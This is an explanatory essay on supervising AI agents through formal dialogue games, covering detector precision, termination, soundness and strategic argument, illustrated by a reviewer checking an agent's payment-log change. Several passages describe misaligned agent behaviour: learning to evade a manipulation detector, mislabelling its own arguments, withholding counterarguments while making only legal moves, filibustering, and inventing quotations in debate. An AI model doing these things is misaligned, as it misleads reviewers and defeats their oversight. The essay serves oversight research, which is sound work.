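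The same detector would look much better in a test where half of the turns contained a shift, because about 95% of its alerts would be right. Test sets often contain more manipulation than ordinary conversation does. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) started from 102,000 everyday dialogues. Because manipulation was rare in them, the researchers used a language model to pick out likely cases for people to label. This saves work, but a detector's precision on such a selection is a poor guide to its precision in use.

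An alert that is right 27% of the time can still be useful if responding to it takes little effort. A flagged turn is more than 13 times as likely to contain a shift as a turn chosen at random, and the reviewer can respond by asking, "Is that a fact about the log or a reason to approve the change?" The alert would be a poor basis for rejecting the change or punishing the agent.

### Training a model against the detector

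A developer might want to train the agent to avoid alerts. The agent could learn to stay within the declared type of dialogue, or it could learn to shift in ways that the detector misses, for example by replacing "the safest design you could ask for" with a list of true but carefully chosen facts. Training would reward both because both produce fewer alerts, and the agent may learn whichever is easier.

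Suppose that after training the agent still makes an illicit shift in 2% of turns, but the detector catches only 10% of them. If the rate of false alarms stays the same, the number of alerts in 10,000 turns falls from 670 to 510. The agent is shifting as often as before, but the drop in alerts makes it look as if it has improved. Among turns without an alert, the share that contain an illicit shift rises from about 0.2% before training to 1.9%. That is close to the 2% rate across all turns, so the absence of an alert provides almost no reassurance.

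Choosing between versions of an agent by how many alerts they trigger has a similar but weaker effect. A developer can limit the damage by keeping the detector out of training and having people label a random sample of turns, including turns without an alert. The same problem can arise when a protocol has the agent label its own turns, because an agent that loses reward for every "argument" has an incentive to label its arguments as answers. Opening the settings file is still a useful check in either case, because training the agent to avoid alerts doesn't change what the file contains.

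## Formal dialogue games and when they end

The reviewer of the payment change has one afternoon, so a dialogue that never ends is useless, however good its arguments are. Whether a dialogue must end depends on its rules, which are unwritten in ordinary conversation. A dialogue game is a formal system with explicit rules for which moves are allowed, what they commit speakers to, when the exchange ends and with what outcome. Researchers can use these rules to prove that every dialogue in the game ends, or to find one that doesn't.

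### The parts of a dialogue game

Prakken's 2006 review, which covers games for persuasion, gives a general specification. Its main parts are:

| Part | What it specifies | For the payment change |
|---|---|---|
| Topic language | The statements under discussion, each with its negation | "The log is safe", "The log is not safe" |
| Communication language | The moves that participants can make with these statements | Claiming that the log is safe, asking why |
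| Participants | Who takes part, and in which role | The agent as proponent of "the log is safe", the reviewer as opponent |
| Commitment rules | How each move changes what a participant is committed to | Claiming that the log is safe commits the agent to it |
| Protocol | Which moves are allowed next | After "Why?", the agent must give a reason or retract |
| Outcome rules | Who wins | The reviewer wins if the agent retracts |

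The protocol is a function P that takes the dialogue so far, d, and returns P(d), the set of moves allowed next. A dialogue has terminated when P(d) is empty, meaning nobody has a legal move left. Some games also have a context, knowledge that everyone must accept throughout, such as the relevant laws in a court case.

Most games use some version of these six moves, where p is a statement and S is a set of reasons:

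| Move | Meaning | Effect on the speaker's commitments | Typical replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim p | p is true | Adds p | why p, claim not-p, concede p |
| why p | Give me a reason to believe p | None | p since S, retract p |
| concede p | I accept p | Adds p | None |
| retract p | I am not, or no longer, committed to p | Removes p | None |
| p since S | p is true for reasons S | Adds the statements in S, and in some games p | why or concede, for any statement in S |
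| question p | Do you think p is true? | None | claim p, claim not-p, retract p |

The effect of a move depends only on the move and the speaker's commitments just before it, so a program can update the record without rereading the conversation.

The moves alone don't make a conversation orderly. In Mackenzie's 1979 system, Wilma can claim p, Bob can claim q, Wilma can ask about r, Bob can claim not-r, and Wilma can then retract s, which nobody had mentioned. Mackenzie did not define when a dialogue ends.

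### A dispute about a car

Prakken illustrates the rules with a dispute between Paul and Olga over whether Paul's car is safe. The table shows each speaker's commitments after every move, including only those that hold under all the usual rules. "Reports" is short for "newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause", "unreliable" for "newspapers are unreliable about technology", and "fast" for "the car's top speed is very high".

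| Move | Paul's commitments | Olga's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paul: claim safe | safe | – |
| 2. Olga: why safe | safe | – |
| 3. Paul: safe since airbag | safe, airbag | – |
| 4. Olga: concede airbag | safe, airbag | airbag |
| 5. Olga: claim not safe | safe, airbag | airbag, not safe |
| 6. Paul: why not safe | safe, airbag | airbag, not safe |
| 7. Olga: not safe since reports | safe, airbag | airbag, not safe, reports |
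| 8. Paul: concede reports | safe, airbag, reports | airbag, not safe, reports |
| 9. Paul: that proves nothing, since unreliable | safe, airbag, reports, unreliable | airbag, not safe, reports |
| 10. Olga: not safe since fast | safe, airbag, reports, unreliable | airbag, not safe, reports, fast |
| 11. Paul: retract safe | airbag, reports, unreliable | airbag, not safe, reports, fast |

Olga can concede that the car has an airbag without conceding that it is safe. Paul accepts that the reports exist but denies that they prove anything. Olga never answers his point about newspapers, because her argument about speed makes an answer unnecessary. When Paul retracts his claim that the car is safe, he does not commit himself to the claim that it is not safe. In pure persuasion, his retraction still ends the dialogue, and Olga wins.

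Nothing forced Paul to retract. He could have asked why Olga thought the car was fast, and then challenged whatever she answered.

### Ways to argue forever

The simplest way to keep a dialogue going is to challenge each answer. Wilma claims p, Bob asks why, Wilma answers "since q", Bob asks why q, and so on. Prakken concludes that termination can generally be proved only if premises must come from the context or from the participants' existing beliefs. A language model can always write another reason, while people usually run out after a few rounds.

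Two arguments that attack each other can also continue forever. In 1995, Phan Minh Dung introduced argumentation frameworks, which consist of a set of arguments and a relation stating which of them attack which. The value-based frameworks used in examination dialogue add values to this. Suppose the payment change has produced two arguments:

- A: The agent's tests show that refunds never reach the log, so the scanner's warning is a false alarm.
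- B: The scanner shows that refunds do reach the log, so the tests missed a route.

In a simple game on this framework, the proponent puts forward an argument, and then each party in turn must attack the other's latest argument. Whoever cannot do so loses. If the agent plays A and the reviewer replies with B, the agent can only play A again, and the exchange repeats forever. If a rule forbids the proponent to repeat an argument, the agent loses after two moves because it has nothing else to play.

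This result matches a cautious standard called grounded semantics. It first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and continues until there is nothing to add. Since A and B attack each other, there is no unattacked argument to start from, so it accepts neither.

If the rule instead barred the opponent from repeating arguments, the agent could answer B with A, the reviewer would have no reply left, and the agent would win. A reviewer who opened the same game with B would win too. A ban on repetition can therefore also assign the burden of proof, because it determines who loses when the evidence is balanced.

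Ho and Schlobach (2025), in *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation*, meet this problem when they explain answers from databases that contain contradictions. In one example, the database contains only two facts, which cannot both be true, yet the tree of attacks and counterattacks is infinite. Under the grounded standard, the proponent can win only if the tree is finite, so the proponent fails. Under a more lenient standard, a fact only has to belong to some consistent part of the database. Here they rule out redundant repetition, and the proponent can win. If there are finitely many arguments, any endless line of attack must eventually repeat one, so a program can recognize an infinite tree without following it forever.

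A program can loop forever while building a single argument, before anyone attacks it. Ho and Schlobach give an example with the rules "if P then Q" and "if Q then P". A program searching for support for P can go from P to Q and back to P endlessly, even though P is also listed as a fact. Ho and Schlobach avoid this by requiring rules without such cycles. An agent would be caught in a similar loop if it defended "the log is safe" with "it exposes no customer data" and then defended that claim with "the log is safe".

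### What the termination proofs require

A dialogue can go on forever even when each agent has a finite number of beliefs. In *Analysis of Dialogical Argumentation via Finite State Machines*, Hunter (2014) describes a dialogue in which one agent believes a and the other believes not-a. On every turn, an agent deletes the other's claim from the public record and adds its own. The dialogue has only three states (no claim, a, and not-a), but it switches between the last two forever. Hunter's program maps every state that a dialogue can reach from a given start, so a designer can check in advance whether the dialogue can end and whether it must. In his other examples, an agent can't reuse an argument after attacking with it, which is one way to prevent repetition.

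In *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003), agents can use only statements from their finite knowledge bases, and a dialogue ends as soon as one of them repeats a move. The agents have only finitely many different moves, so every dialogue ends.

This general argument allows extremely long dialogues, because any subset of the statements could serve as the reasons for a claim. Two agents with 20 statements between them have more than a million subsets. Parsons and colleagues prove much lower limits for their specific protocols:

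| Dialogue | The maximum length grows no faster than |
|---|---|
| Any that meets the two conditions | 2ⁿ, where n is the number of statements the agents have between them |
| Information-seeking | The number of statements the answering agent has |
| Inquiry | The number of statements the agents have between them |
| Persuasion | The number of statements in the larger knowledge base |

In the information-seeking protocol, the reviewer asks whether the log is safe, and the agent says that it is. If the reviewer cannot accept this, they can only challenge it, and the agent gives its reasons: the log records only order numbers, and order numbers identify nobody. The reviewer accepts the first reason and challenges the second. The agent can support it only by restating it. The reviewer still can't accept it and can only repeat the challenge, which ends the dialogue. In the worst case, the reviewer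 has to go through everything the agent knows once.

The dialogue ends quickly partly because the reviewer never says what is wrong with the second reason, so the agent cannot respond to the objection. Parsons and colleagues defend this for information-seeking dialogues, but their persuasion protocol is similarly restrictive. When Prakken ran the car dispute through it, the dialogue ended without agreement. Only one speaker got to develop an argument, which was Olga if she was willing to assert anything she had an argument for, and Paul if she asserted only what survived every objection she knew of.

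By contrast, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002) warn in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* that a more flexible protocol could run forever, because it let agents interrupt at several points to question any statement.

Another approach is to restrict how participants choose among legal moves. *A Generative Framework for Argumentation-Based Inquiry Dialogues* (Black, 2006) develops the inquiry system associated with Black and Hunter. Most systems define which moves are legal and leave the choice to the participants, but this one adds a strategy that selects exactly one of them. This lets Black analyze the dialogues that the system will produce, including when they terminate. A participant that ignored the strategy could make legal moves that the analysis does not cover.

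### Liberal and relevant protocols

Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, considers proofs that a dialogue will end to be of limited practical value, since participants can learn new things during it and can always challenge another premise. He instead defines who is winning at any moment. A move that makes or attacks a point is "in" if the other party has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out", and is otherwise out. The proponent is ahead while the opening claim is in.

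In the car dispute, Paul is ahead after his claim, Olga after she asks why, and Paul again after he mentions the airbag. Olga retakes the lead with her argument from the newspapers, Paul with his reply about their reliability, and Olga for good with her argument about speed. Whoever is behind has what Prakken calls a burden to attack, which works like the tactical burden in his model of a court.

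He then compares protocols that give participants different amounts of freedom:

| Protocol | What a participant may do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Make any suitable reply to any earlier move by the other party, in turns of any length | The dialogue can wander, so it depends on cooperation |
| Weakly relevant | Attack only if this creates a new way to win or removes one of the other party's | The other party may have to answer several attacks to get ahead again |
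| Strongly relevant | Attack only if this changes who is ahead, after which the turn passes | Nobody can make two independent attacks in one turn |
| One reply per move | Answer each move once, without returning to it | Some good arguments become available too late |

Suppose the agent defends the log by citing a settings file that it says is up to date. When the reviewer challenges the file's contents, the agent withdraws the point and cites a test instead. Under a liberal protocol, the reviewer could still argue that the file is out of date. Protocols that require relevance forbid this, because the agent no longer relies on the file.

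Protocols that allow only one reply to each statement can be unfair, as Prakken shows using a dialogue with the same structure as this example. Suppose the agent says, "The log is safe, since it records only order numbers." The reviewer replies that a scanner flagged the log. The agent answers that the scanner flags every file available to the support firm's staff, who can search for customers by order number. The agent has now revealed that the staff can turn order numbers into names, which is a much better objection to its opening statement. But the reviewer has already used the only reply allowed to that statement.

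Strong relevance has a drawback for oversight too. A reviewer who knows of two leaks can mention only one per turn, since the first already puts the reviewer ahead. If the agent has no answer, the dialogue may end without anyone mentioning the second. One leak is enough to reject the change, but whoever repairs it needs to know about both. The relevance rule also checks only the structure of a dialogue, not its content, and Prakken notes that it would accept "the earth is round" as a reason why somebody owes you money.

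None of these protocols guarantees that a dialogue will end. Each "why?" puts the opponent ahead and each new reason puts the proponent ahead, so even an endless series of challenges is strongly relevant. The exchange of A and B can also continue forever, because Prakken only forbids giving the same reply to the same move twice, and each repetition of A answers a new move.

### Why conversations with AI need a limit

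Parsons and colleagues restricted their study to artificial languages to avoid the complexity of natural ones. In an artificial language, a program can detect a repeated move by comparing symbols. In English, the agent can repeat a claim in different words, such as "the log contains only order numbers", "nothing except the order number is recorded", and "each entry consists of an order number". A program that compares wording would count these as three different moves.

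A word limit makes the number of possible messages finite, but a dialogue could still run far longer than an afternoon before using them all up. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, and although most are nonsense, a great many make sense.

Another model could judge whether two messages mean the same thing, but whether the dialogue ends would then depend on that judgment. If the model is too lenient, the agent can prolong the dialogue by rewording its claim. If it is too strict, it might reject "refunds add only order numbers to the log" as a repetition of "sales add only order numbers to the log", even though the reviewer needs to know both.

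The agent can add to its knowledge during the dialogue by opening more files or running more tests, and it can also invent a premise. Prakken expected self-interested software to explore every possibility to avoid losing, which fairly describes a debater trained to win.

A team could restore the conditions for termination by having the participants write a numbered list of statements at the start and argue only about those. This would suit a routine check. But if refunds weren't on the list, the participants couldn't raise them later.

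### Ending without settling

A limit on rounds guarantees that a dialogue will end, but not that it will settle the question. AI debate and Disagreement Resolution both have such a limit. In one of Walton and Krabbe's games, participants have a fixed number of turns, and a participant wins only if the other side concedes. Prakken works through a dialogue under these rules that would have no winner if it ended where his example stops.

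If the game has to produce a verdict, it needs a rule for disputes that are still open at the limit. The choice of rule can matter more than the arguments. Suppose a limit had stopped Paul and Olga just before or just after her argument about speed:

| Rule at the limit | Winner if they stop after move 9 | Winner if they stop after move 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wins only if the other side has given in | Nobody | Nobody |
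| Whoever is ahead wins | Paul | Olga |
| The claim fails unless Olga has conceded it | Olga | Olga |
| The claim stands unless Paul has retracted it | Paul | Paul |

The last two rules place the entire burden of proof on one side. Parsons and colleagues place it on the persuader, who fails if the arguments are equally strong. Letting whoever is ahead win favors the last speaker, since nobody can answer the final argument, even though this rule looks more neutral.

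Each rule also gives one side a reason to waste time. If the claim fails by default, the opponent can keep asking "why?" until the limit, which takes far less effort than answering. If it stands by default, the proponent can use up the rounds with new reasons. Prakken calls this filibustering and mentions two remedies: a third party who can require the challenger to argue against the claim, and a context that nobody may dispute. For the payment change, the context could contain the settings file and the list of the support firm's permissions. A chain of challenges would then stop when it reached a line in either one.

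If time runs out, the reviewer should probably let the claim "the log is safe" fail, because a leak would do far more harm than a delay. The agent then has to make its case within the limit and gains nothing by stalling. But sending the change back under this rule does not mean anyone found a leak. The reviewer should record which challenge was still unanswered, so that the next review can start there.

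## What soundness and completeness mean for honest participants

A dialogue can end quickly and still give the reviewer a bad answer, so researchers who design dialogue games try to prove two more properties. A dialogue is sound relative to beliefs if everything it establishes follows from the participants' pooled information, and complete if it establishes everything that information supports on the question at issue. *Tractable Inquiry in Information-Rich Environments* (2015) defines both properties for strategies by comparing the group's conclusions with those of a single reasoner who holds all the participants' beliefs.

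Neither property guarantees true conclusions. If both participants wrongly believe that the support firm cannot look up order numbers, they will draw the wrong conclusions that follow from that belief, even in a sound and complete dialogue.

"Pooled information" can also mean either everything the participants believe between them or only what they have stated. The two differ as soon as a participant leaves something out.

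### Black and Hunter's inquiry system

*An Inquiry Dialogue System* (Black and Hunter, 2009) proves both properties for everything the participants believe. The system has two agents, each with a finite set of beliefs. A belief is either a fact, such as "the log records only order numbers", or a rule, such as "if a log records only order numbers, it is safe". Every belief can be challenged and has a rank. In medicine, for example, an established guideline might outrank a small trial. An argument is a minimal consistent set of beliefs from which a claim follows, and it is only as strong as its lowest-ranked belief.

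The agents can hold two types of dialogue:

- **Argument inquiry** builds an argument that neither agent may be able to build alone. One agent opens it with a rule that leads to the desired claim, and both then look for support for the rule's conditions. If a condition depends on another rule, they open a second argument inquiry inside the first.
- **Warrant inquiry** tests whether an argument survives objections. The agents build a tree with an argument for the claim at the root and the counterarguments to each argument below it. An argument stands if it has no counterarguments or if all of them fall, and it falls if at least one of them stands. The claim is warranted if the root stands.

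A counterargument counts if it is at least as strong as the part of an argument it attacks, and only a stronger argument can answer an evenly matched counterargument. A tie therefore defeats the claim, which suits a reviewer who wants to reject the claim "the log is safe" when the evidence is balanced.

The exhaustive strategy chooses each agent's next move by telling it to do the first thing on this list that it can:

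1. Assert a relevant argument, using its own beliefs and anything the other agent has stated.
2. Open an argument inquiry about a relevant rule that it believes.
3. Offer to close the dialogue.

The dialogue ends only when both agents offer to close, one directly after the other, so neither can cut it short.

In Black and Hunter's medical example, a surgeon's agent and a patient's agent build two arguments that neither could build alone. The surgeon's agent has a rule that recommends a mammogram for breast pain that does not follow the menstrual cycle, and the patient's agent knows that the patient has such pain. Together, these give an argument for a mammogram. But the surgeon's agent also has a higher-ranked rule against mammograms in pregnancy, and the patient's agent knows that the patient is pregnant. This gives a second argument, which defeats the first, so the mammogram is not warranted.

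Two agents could get the same result by sharing all their beliefs, but Black and Hunter argue that privacy concerns may rule this out and that sending large collections of beliefs takes a lot of resources. In the payment change example, the support firm's system could take part in an inquiry without giving anyone its customer records.

### Why the theorem holds

Let p be "the log records only order numbers" and q be "the log is safe". The agent that wrote the change believes p. A second AI, which knows the company's privacy policy, believes that p implies q. Under the exhaustive strategy, an argument inquiry runs as follows:

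| Move | Agent's commitments | Second AI's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Second AI opens an inquiry into "p implies q" | – | – |
| 2. Agent asserts p | p | – |
| 3. Second AI asserts q, since p and p implies q | p | p, p implies q |
| 4. Agent offers to close | p | p, p implies q |
| 5. Second AI offers to close | p | p, p implies q |

Soundness follows from the first item of the strategy. An agent may build arguments only from its own beliefs and the other agent's statements, so nothing enters the public record unless one of the agents believes it. Any argument that can be built from the record can therefore also be built from the agents' pooled beliefs.

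Completeness follows from the third item. An agent offers to close only when it has no relevant argument or rule left. If it had not yet stated p, it would still have a move to make. So when both agents close, the record must contain every belief that an argument for q needs. In a longer argument, the same reasoning applies to each rule in the chain. Both agents eventually close because they have finitely many beliefs and may not repeat themselves.

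For warrant inquiry, Black and Hunter prove that the tree built from the record is the same one a single agent with both participants' beliefs would build. The record contains only their beliefs, so every branch of its tree also appears in the single agent's tree. No branch is missing, because a participant with an argument that would change the tree has to assert it.

This theorem covers only the first argument anyone offers for the claim. If the agent's first argument for "the log is safe" fails, the dialogue ends without a warrant, even if a second argument would have succeeded. The result is therefore a verdict only on the first argument.

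Simpler dialogue rules can fail to find a proof that the participants could build from their combined knowledge. Parsons and colleagues show this for the inquiry protocol in their 2002 analysis. Suppose one AI knows two rules: the log is unsafe if its time stamps identify customers, and it is unsafe if refunds add addresses. The other AI knows that refunds add addresses. If the first AI begins with the rule about time stamps, the dialogue ends, because the second has nothing to contribute and the protocol does not let them go back and try the other rule. Parsons and colleagues suggest letting agents backtrack or put forward all their relevant rules, and the exhaustive strategy does the latter.

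Agents can achieve completeness without saying everything that could be relevant. Black developed a second strategy that is also sound and complete but often produces a smaller tree, because the agents leave out redundant branches. The smaller size would matter to a reviewer who has to read the tree.

### When the conclusion is wrong

Now let the two AIs hold a warrant inquiry about q, with all their beliefs ranked equally. The table compares four versions:

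| Version | Result of the dialogue | Result for one reasoner with all their beliefs | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is true, and nobody knows of a counterargument because there is none | Warranted | Warranted | The log is safe |
| The agent honestly believes p, but refunds add addresses to the log | Warranted | Warranted | The log is not safe |
| The agent knows that support staff can turn order numbers into names and that this makes the log unsafe, and says so | Not warranted | Not warranted | The log is not safe |
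| The agent knows this but keeps it back | Warranted | Not warranted | The log is not safe |

In the second version, the dialogue is sound but its conclusion is false. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that p is true. Somebody has to look at the log to catch this mistake.

The last version does violate the theorem's assumptions. The omission makes the dialogue unsound, because it warrants a claim that the pooled beliefs would defeat. In an argument inquiry, an omission can threaten only completeness. It can prevent the participants from finding an argument, but it can't make them find one that the pooled beliefs don't support.

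Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*, prove a general version of this difference for agents that state only what they believe. Any argument built from the agents' statements can also be built from their combined knowledge. This relationship doesn't hold for arguments that have to survive objections, because one more fact can defeat an argument that looked secure.

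The reviewer can't detect a withheld counterargument by checking whether the agents followed the rules. Black and Hunter note that anyone can check whether a move was legal, since the rules refer only to the public record. But the strategy depends on private beliefs, and an agent that withholds a counterargument violates the strategy while making only legal moves, because offering to close is always legal.

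Black and Hunter also think their warrant inquiries closely resemble the dialogues in one of Prakken's systems for persuasion. In their view, the two systems differ in how participants choose among the legal moves. Inquirers put forward everything that bears on the result, while persuaders choose what helps their side. An agent can therefore turn an inquiry into persuasion by choosing what to leave out, and the transcript will still look like an inquiry.

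Pooling beliefs isn't always the right standard. Black and Hunter give the example of a medical student who discusses a diagnosis with a consultant. The best outcome might be the one the consultant would reach without the student's beliefs, because one of the student's mistaken beliefs could defeat a good argument. The same can happen when a weak model and a strong one conduct an inquiry together, unless somebody ranks their beliefs sensibly.

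### Judging only what the participants said

Other theorems use the narrower benchmark. In Fan and Toni's *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (2014), two agents contribute rules, assumptions, and "contraries", which state what would count against an assumption. These form a shared framework, and a dialogue succeeds if its opening claim is acceptable in that framework. The model does not depend on the type of dialogue, so it can support information-seeking, persuasion and negotiation as well as inquiry.

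Fan and Toni prove soundness for three standards of acceptability, which require a claim to rest on an admissible, grounded or ideal set of assumptions. An admissible set does not attack itself and counterattacks everything that attacks it. The grounded set is the smallest admissible set that contains everything it defends. An ideal set is admissible and is contained in every admissible set that is as large as it can be.

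The choice of standard can change the result. In the earlier refund example, argument A relies on the agent's tests, argument B relies on the scanner, and each attacks the other. B might also undermine itself, for example by citing a scanner manual that says to ignore warnings of this kind.

| Standard | A and B attack each other | B also attacks itself |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | Either can succeed | A can succeed |
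| Grounded | Neither can succeed | Neither can succeed |
| Ideal | Neither can succeed | A can succeed |

Under the admissible standard, the same statements can support "refunds never reach the log" in one dialogue and "refunds do reach the log" in another, and both dialogues are sound. A reviewer who is told that a result is sound therefore needs to know which standard was used. The grounded or ideal standard is better for approving a payment change.

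Fan and Toni do not require the agents to be truthful. An agent may invent a rule and the theorem still holds, because it establishes only that the claim is acceptable given what the agents said. The agents also don't need to store their beliefs as rules and assumptions, as long as they can express their statements in that form. Both features make the framework easier to apply to a language model, whose beliefs nobody can list, but they also limit what a reviewer can conclude from the theorem. A program could confirm that "the log is safe" withstands every objection on record, but the reviewer would still have to find out whether the statements are true and what is missing.

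Prakken (2001), in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, also judges a dispute by what the parties have said. He calls a protocol sound if the proponent can win only when the statements made so far justify the opening argument. He calls it fair if the party those statements support can still win, as long as nobody adds new information. Fairness is a form of completeness that ignores arguments nobody made. Prakken compares this to civil procedures where unstated arguments are legally irrelevant.

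Some protocols that work well when all the information is available from the start are unsound or unfair when information arrives during the dispute. For example, allowing only one reply per statement can be unfair because a party may have used its reply before the best objection becomes available. Prakken defines a protocol that avoids such problems. A conversation with an AI that can open files as it talks would need a similar protocol.

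### Arguments with missing premises

All of this is easiest when arguments are complete, but they seldom are. Logicians call an argument with missing parts an enthymeme. Black and Hunter (2008) explain in *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System* that people omit premises because they can assume some common knowledge. Language models also omit premises. The agent's argument "The log is safe, since it records only order numbers" omits the premise that a log recording only order numbers is safe.

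The listener may then supply the wrong premise. The agent might mean that an order number contains no name, which is true, while the reviewer takes it to mean that nobody at the support firm can find a name from an order number, which is false. They seem to agree, but each has accepted a different argument. Xydis, Hampson and colleagues designed a system for such mismatches in *A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings*.

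In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, Andreas Xydis describes moves that can repair them. A participant can ask why a premise holds or what is supposed to follow from it. A speaker can also ask, "What did you think I meant?" The listener then states the argument they assumed, and the speaker confirms or corrects it. If the agent asked the reviewer this question, the reviewer would state the false premise about the support firm, and the agent would have to say that it had meant something weaker.

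Xydis proves a result that is both soundness and completeness: each incomplete argument in the dialogue has the same status as the full argument its speaker had in mind would have in the framework built from what the participants revealed. The proof covers four standards, including the grounded one. It requires three conditions:

- **Sensibleness:** participants challenge only the other's incomplete arguments and extend only their own.
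- **Honesty:** the words a participant utters come from the argument they intend, and when they later reveal that argument or their understanding of the other's, they do so truthfully.
- **Exhaustiveness:** participants make every move available to them.

The second condition is strange when applied to a language model, because a model asked for its missing premise can always produce one that fits, though that premise may have played no part in the original answer. This may matter less to the reviewer than it seems, since the reviewer can check a stated premise even if the model produced it only when asked.

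Medical teams also need to make unstated reasons explicit. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) distinguishes three requests that people often confuse. An expert asks for an explanation when they accept a claim but don't know why it is true, for a justification when they dispute it, and for a clarification when they don't understand a term. The answers form a record that can later be used to explain the recommendation to a patient or physician.

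In their example, a psychologist suspects depression and an endocrinologist suspects an underactive thyroid. The psychologist comes to agree with the endocrinologist and proposes three hormone tests. When the others try to end the discussion before dealing with one of the tests, the psychologist objects and gives a reason. The endocrinologist explains why that test is unnecessary for now, and all three agree to close the discussion. As in Black and Hunter's system, a participant with something left to say can keep the dialogue open.

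Shaheen and colleagues derived 14 requirements, such as equal participation and a way to resolve disagreements, from 14 articles on communication among medical experts. They checked the game against these requirements, tried out a prototype with users, and concluded that it meets the experts' needs for collaboration. This evidence is useful because a sound dialogue does not help if doctors refuse to use it, and the theorems cannot show whether they will. But users' approval does not show that the recommendations are right.

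### Habits of asserting and accepting

Participants who follow the same rules and know the same facts can still reach different results, because they differ in what they are willing to assert. Parsons and colleagues distinguish three habits. Suppose the agent has one argument that the log is safe and another that it is not:

| Habit | What the agent is willing to assert | If the case against safety is stronger | If the cases are equally strong |
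|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Anything it has an argument for | "Safe" or "not safe" | "Safe" or "not safe" |
| Careful | A claim, unless it has a stronger argument for the opposite | "Not safe" | "Safe" or "not safe" |
| Thoughtful | Only claims whose argument survives every objection it knows | "Not safe" | "I can't say" |

A confident agent can tell the reviewer that the log is safe while knowing a better argument that it isn't. It still believes every step of the argument it gives. Parsons and colleagues defend this habit as a way to save effort. The agent can say what seems reasonable and examine it further only if somebody objects, which works when the listener is able to object.

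Listeners also differ in how readily they accept claims. A credulous listener accepts any claim that comes with an argument. A cautious one accepts a claim unless they have a stronger argument against it, and a skeptical one accepts it only if nothing they know defeats its argument. Caution and skepticism protect only listeners who know something about the subject. A reviewer who doesn't know that support staff can look up order numbers has no argument against the claim that the log is safe. A cautious reviewer in that position accepts the claim without asking for reasons, while a skeptical one asks for the reasons, finds nothing wrong with them, and accepts it too.

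A reviewer has more control over the speaker's habits and can instruct the agent to give its best argument against each claim before asserting it. This asks a confident agent to behave like a thoughtful one, although the instruction alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

Parsons and colleagues see some merit in letting tactics affect the result, since agents may want to influence it. From a designer's point of view, however, they prefer rules under which the same knowledge always leads to the same result, because then one agent cannot mislead another. Black and Hunter want the same in medicine, where safety is critical, and the reviewer should want it too.

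### Which assumptions a language model meets

The theorems do not all rest on the same assumptions. The table lists the main ones and judges how far a language model meets them:

| Assumption | Where it is needed | Does a language model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants make only legal moves | All the systems | Yes, if software rejects illegal moves |
| Statements have an exact logical form | All the proofs about specific claims, though Xydis allows missing parts | Only after translation from ordinary language, which can introduce errors |
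| It is settled which arguments conflict and which are stronger | All the systems, in some form | Partly. The reviewer can rule in advance that the settings file outranks any description of it. |
| Beliefs are finite and stay fixed | Black and Hunter | No. A model can keep producing reasons, and another model's argument can change its answer. |
| Participants assert only what they believe | Black and Hunter, Xydis | Not reliably. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' debate training invented quotations. |
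| Participants state everything relevant | Black and Hunter, Xydis | Not reliably, and the transcript cannot show what is missing |
| Participants can report the argument they had in mind | Xydis | Doubtful, since a model's explanation need not describe how it reached its answer |

Software can handle the first assumption, and a careful reviewer can do much about the next two. The rest concern what happens inside the model. A team can avoid most of them by considering only what the participants said, as Fan and Toni do, and then checking the statements that the conclusion depends on. For the payment change, there could be as few as two statements to check, one about what the log records and one about what the support firm's staff can look up.

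A second AI with its own access to the code can supply some of the facts that nobody else mentioned. The agent's silence about refunds does no harm if another participant knows about them and says so. In Black and Hunter's terms, the pooled beliefs can still include what one participant leaves out if another holds the same belief.

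## Guarantees when a participant may lie

Black and Hunter's theorem protects the reviewer only if both AIs say what they believe and leave out nothing relevant. Cryptographers usually assume that a participant may lie. In an interactive proof, an idea from the 1980s, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true, and the prover may use any strategy. The verifier asks questions, usually choosing some at random so that the prover cannot prepare for them, and then accepts or rejects the statement.

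Such a protocol can fail by accepting a false statement or by rejecting a true one. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the standard definition, which limits both errors:

- **Completeness:** for every true statement, there is an honest prover whom the verifier always accepts. (Other versions allow a small error here too.)
- **Soundness:** for every false statement, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does.

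This kind of soundness differs from soundness relative to beliefs:

| | Soundness relative to beliefs | Soundness against any prover |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The conclusion follows from the participants' pooled information | The verifier seldom accepts a false claim |
| The agent is honestly mistaken | The dialogue may establish a falsehood | The guarantee holds |
| The agent lies or withholds something | No guarantee | The guarantee holds |
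| What the reviewer needs | Honest participants who say everything relevant | Checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim |

The probability that an accepted claim is true depends partly on how common false claims are, as with a detector's alerts. A δ of 5% therefore does not make an accepted claim 95% likely to be true.

### How hard it is to argue strategically

Manipulating a dialogue would not be a practical worry if it were too difficult to do. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) studies how hard it is to choose a winning move. In its game, two players share some facts and rules of inference, and each has further rules that the other doesn't know. On each turn, a player reveals some private rules, which both can then use. If the rules support both a conclusion and its opposite, neither counts as established.

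Suppose the agent wants to establish that the log is safe and has two arguments. The first is that a test found no names in the log. The second is that the support staff don't need names there, because they can look up any payment by its order number. The reviewer knows that anyone who can look up a payment also sees the customer's name. If the agent gives only the first argument, it wins, because the reviewer has no reason to think the staff can look anything up. If the agent also gave the second, the reviewer would learn that they can and could infer that they see customers' names.

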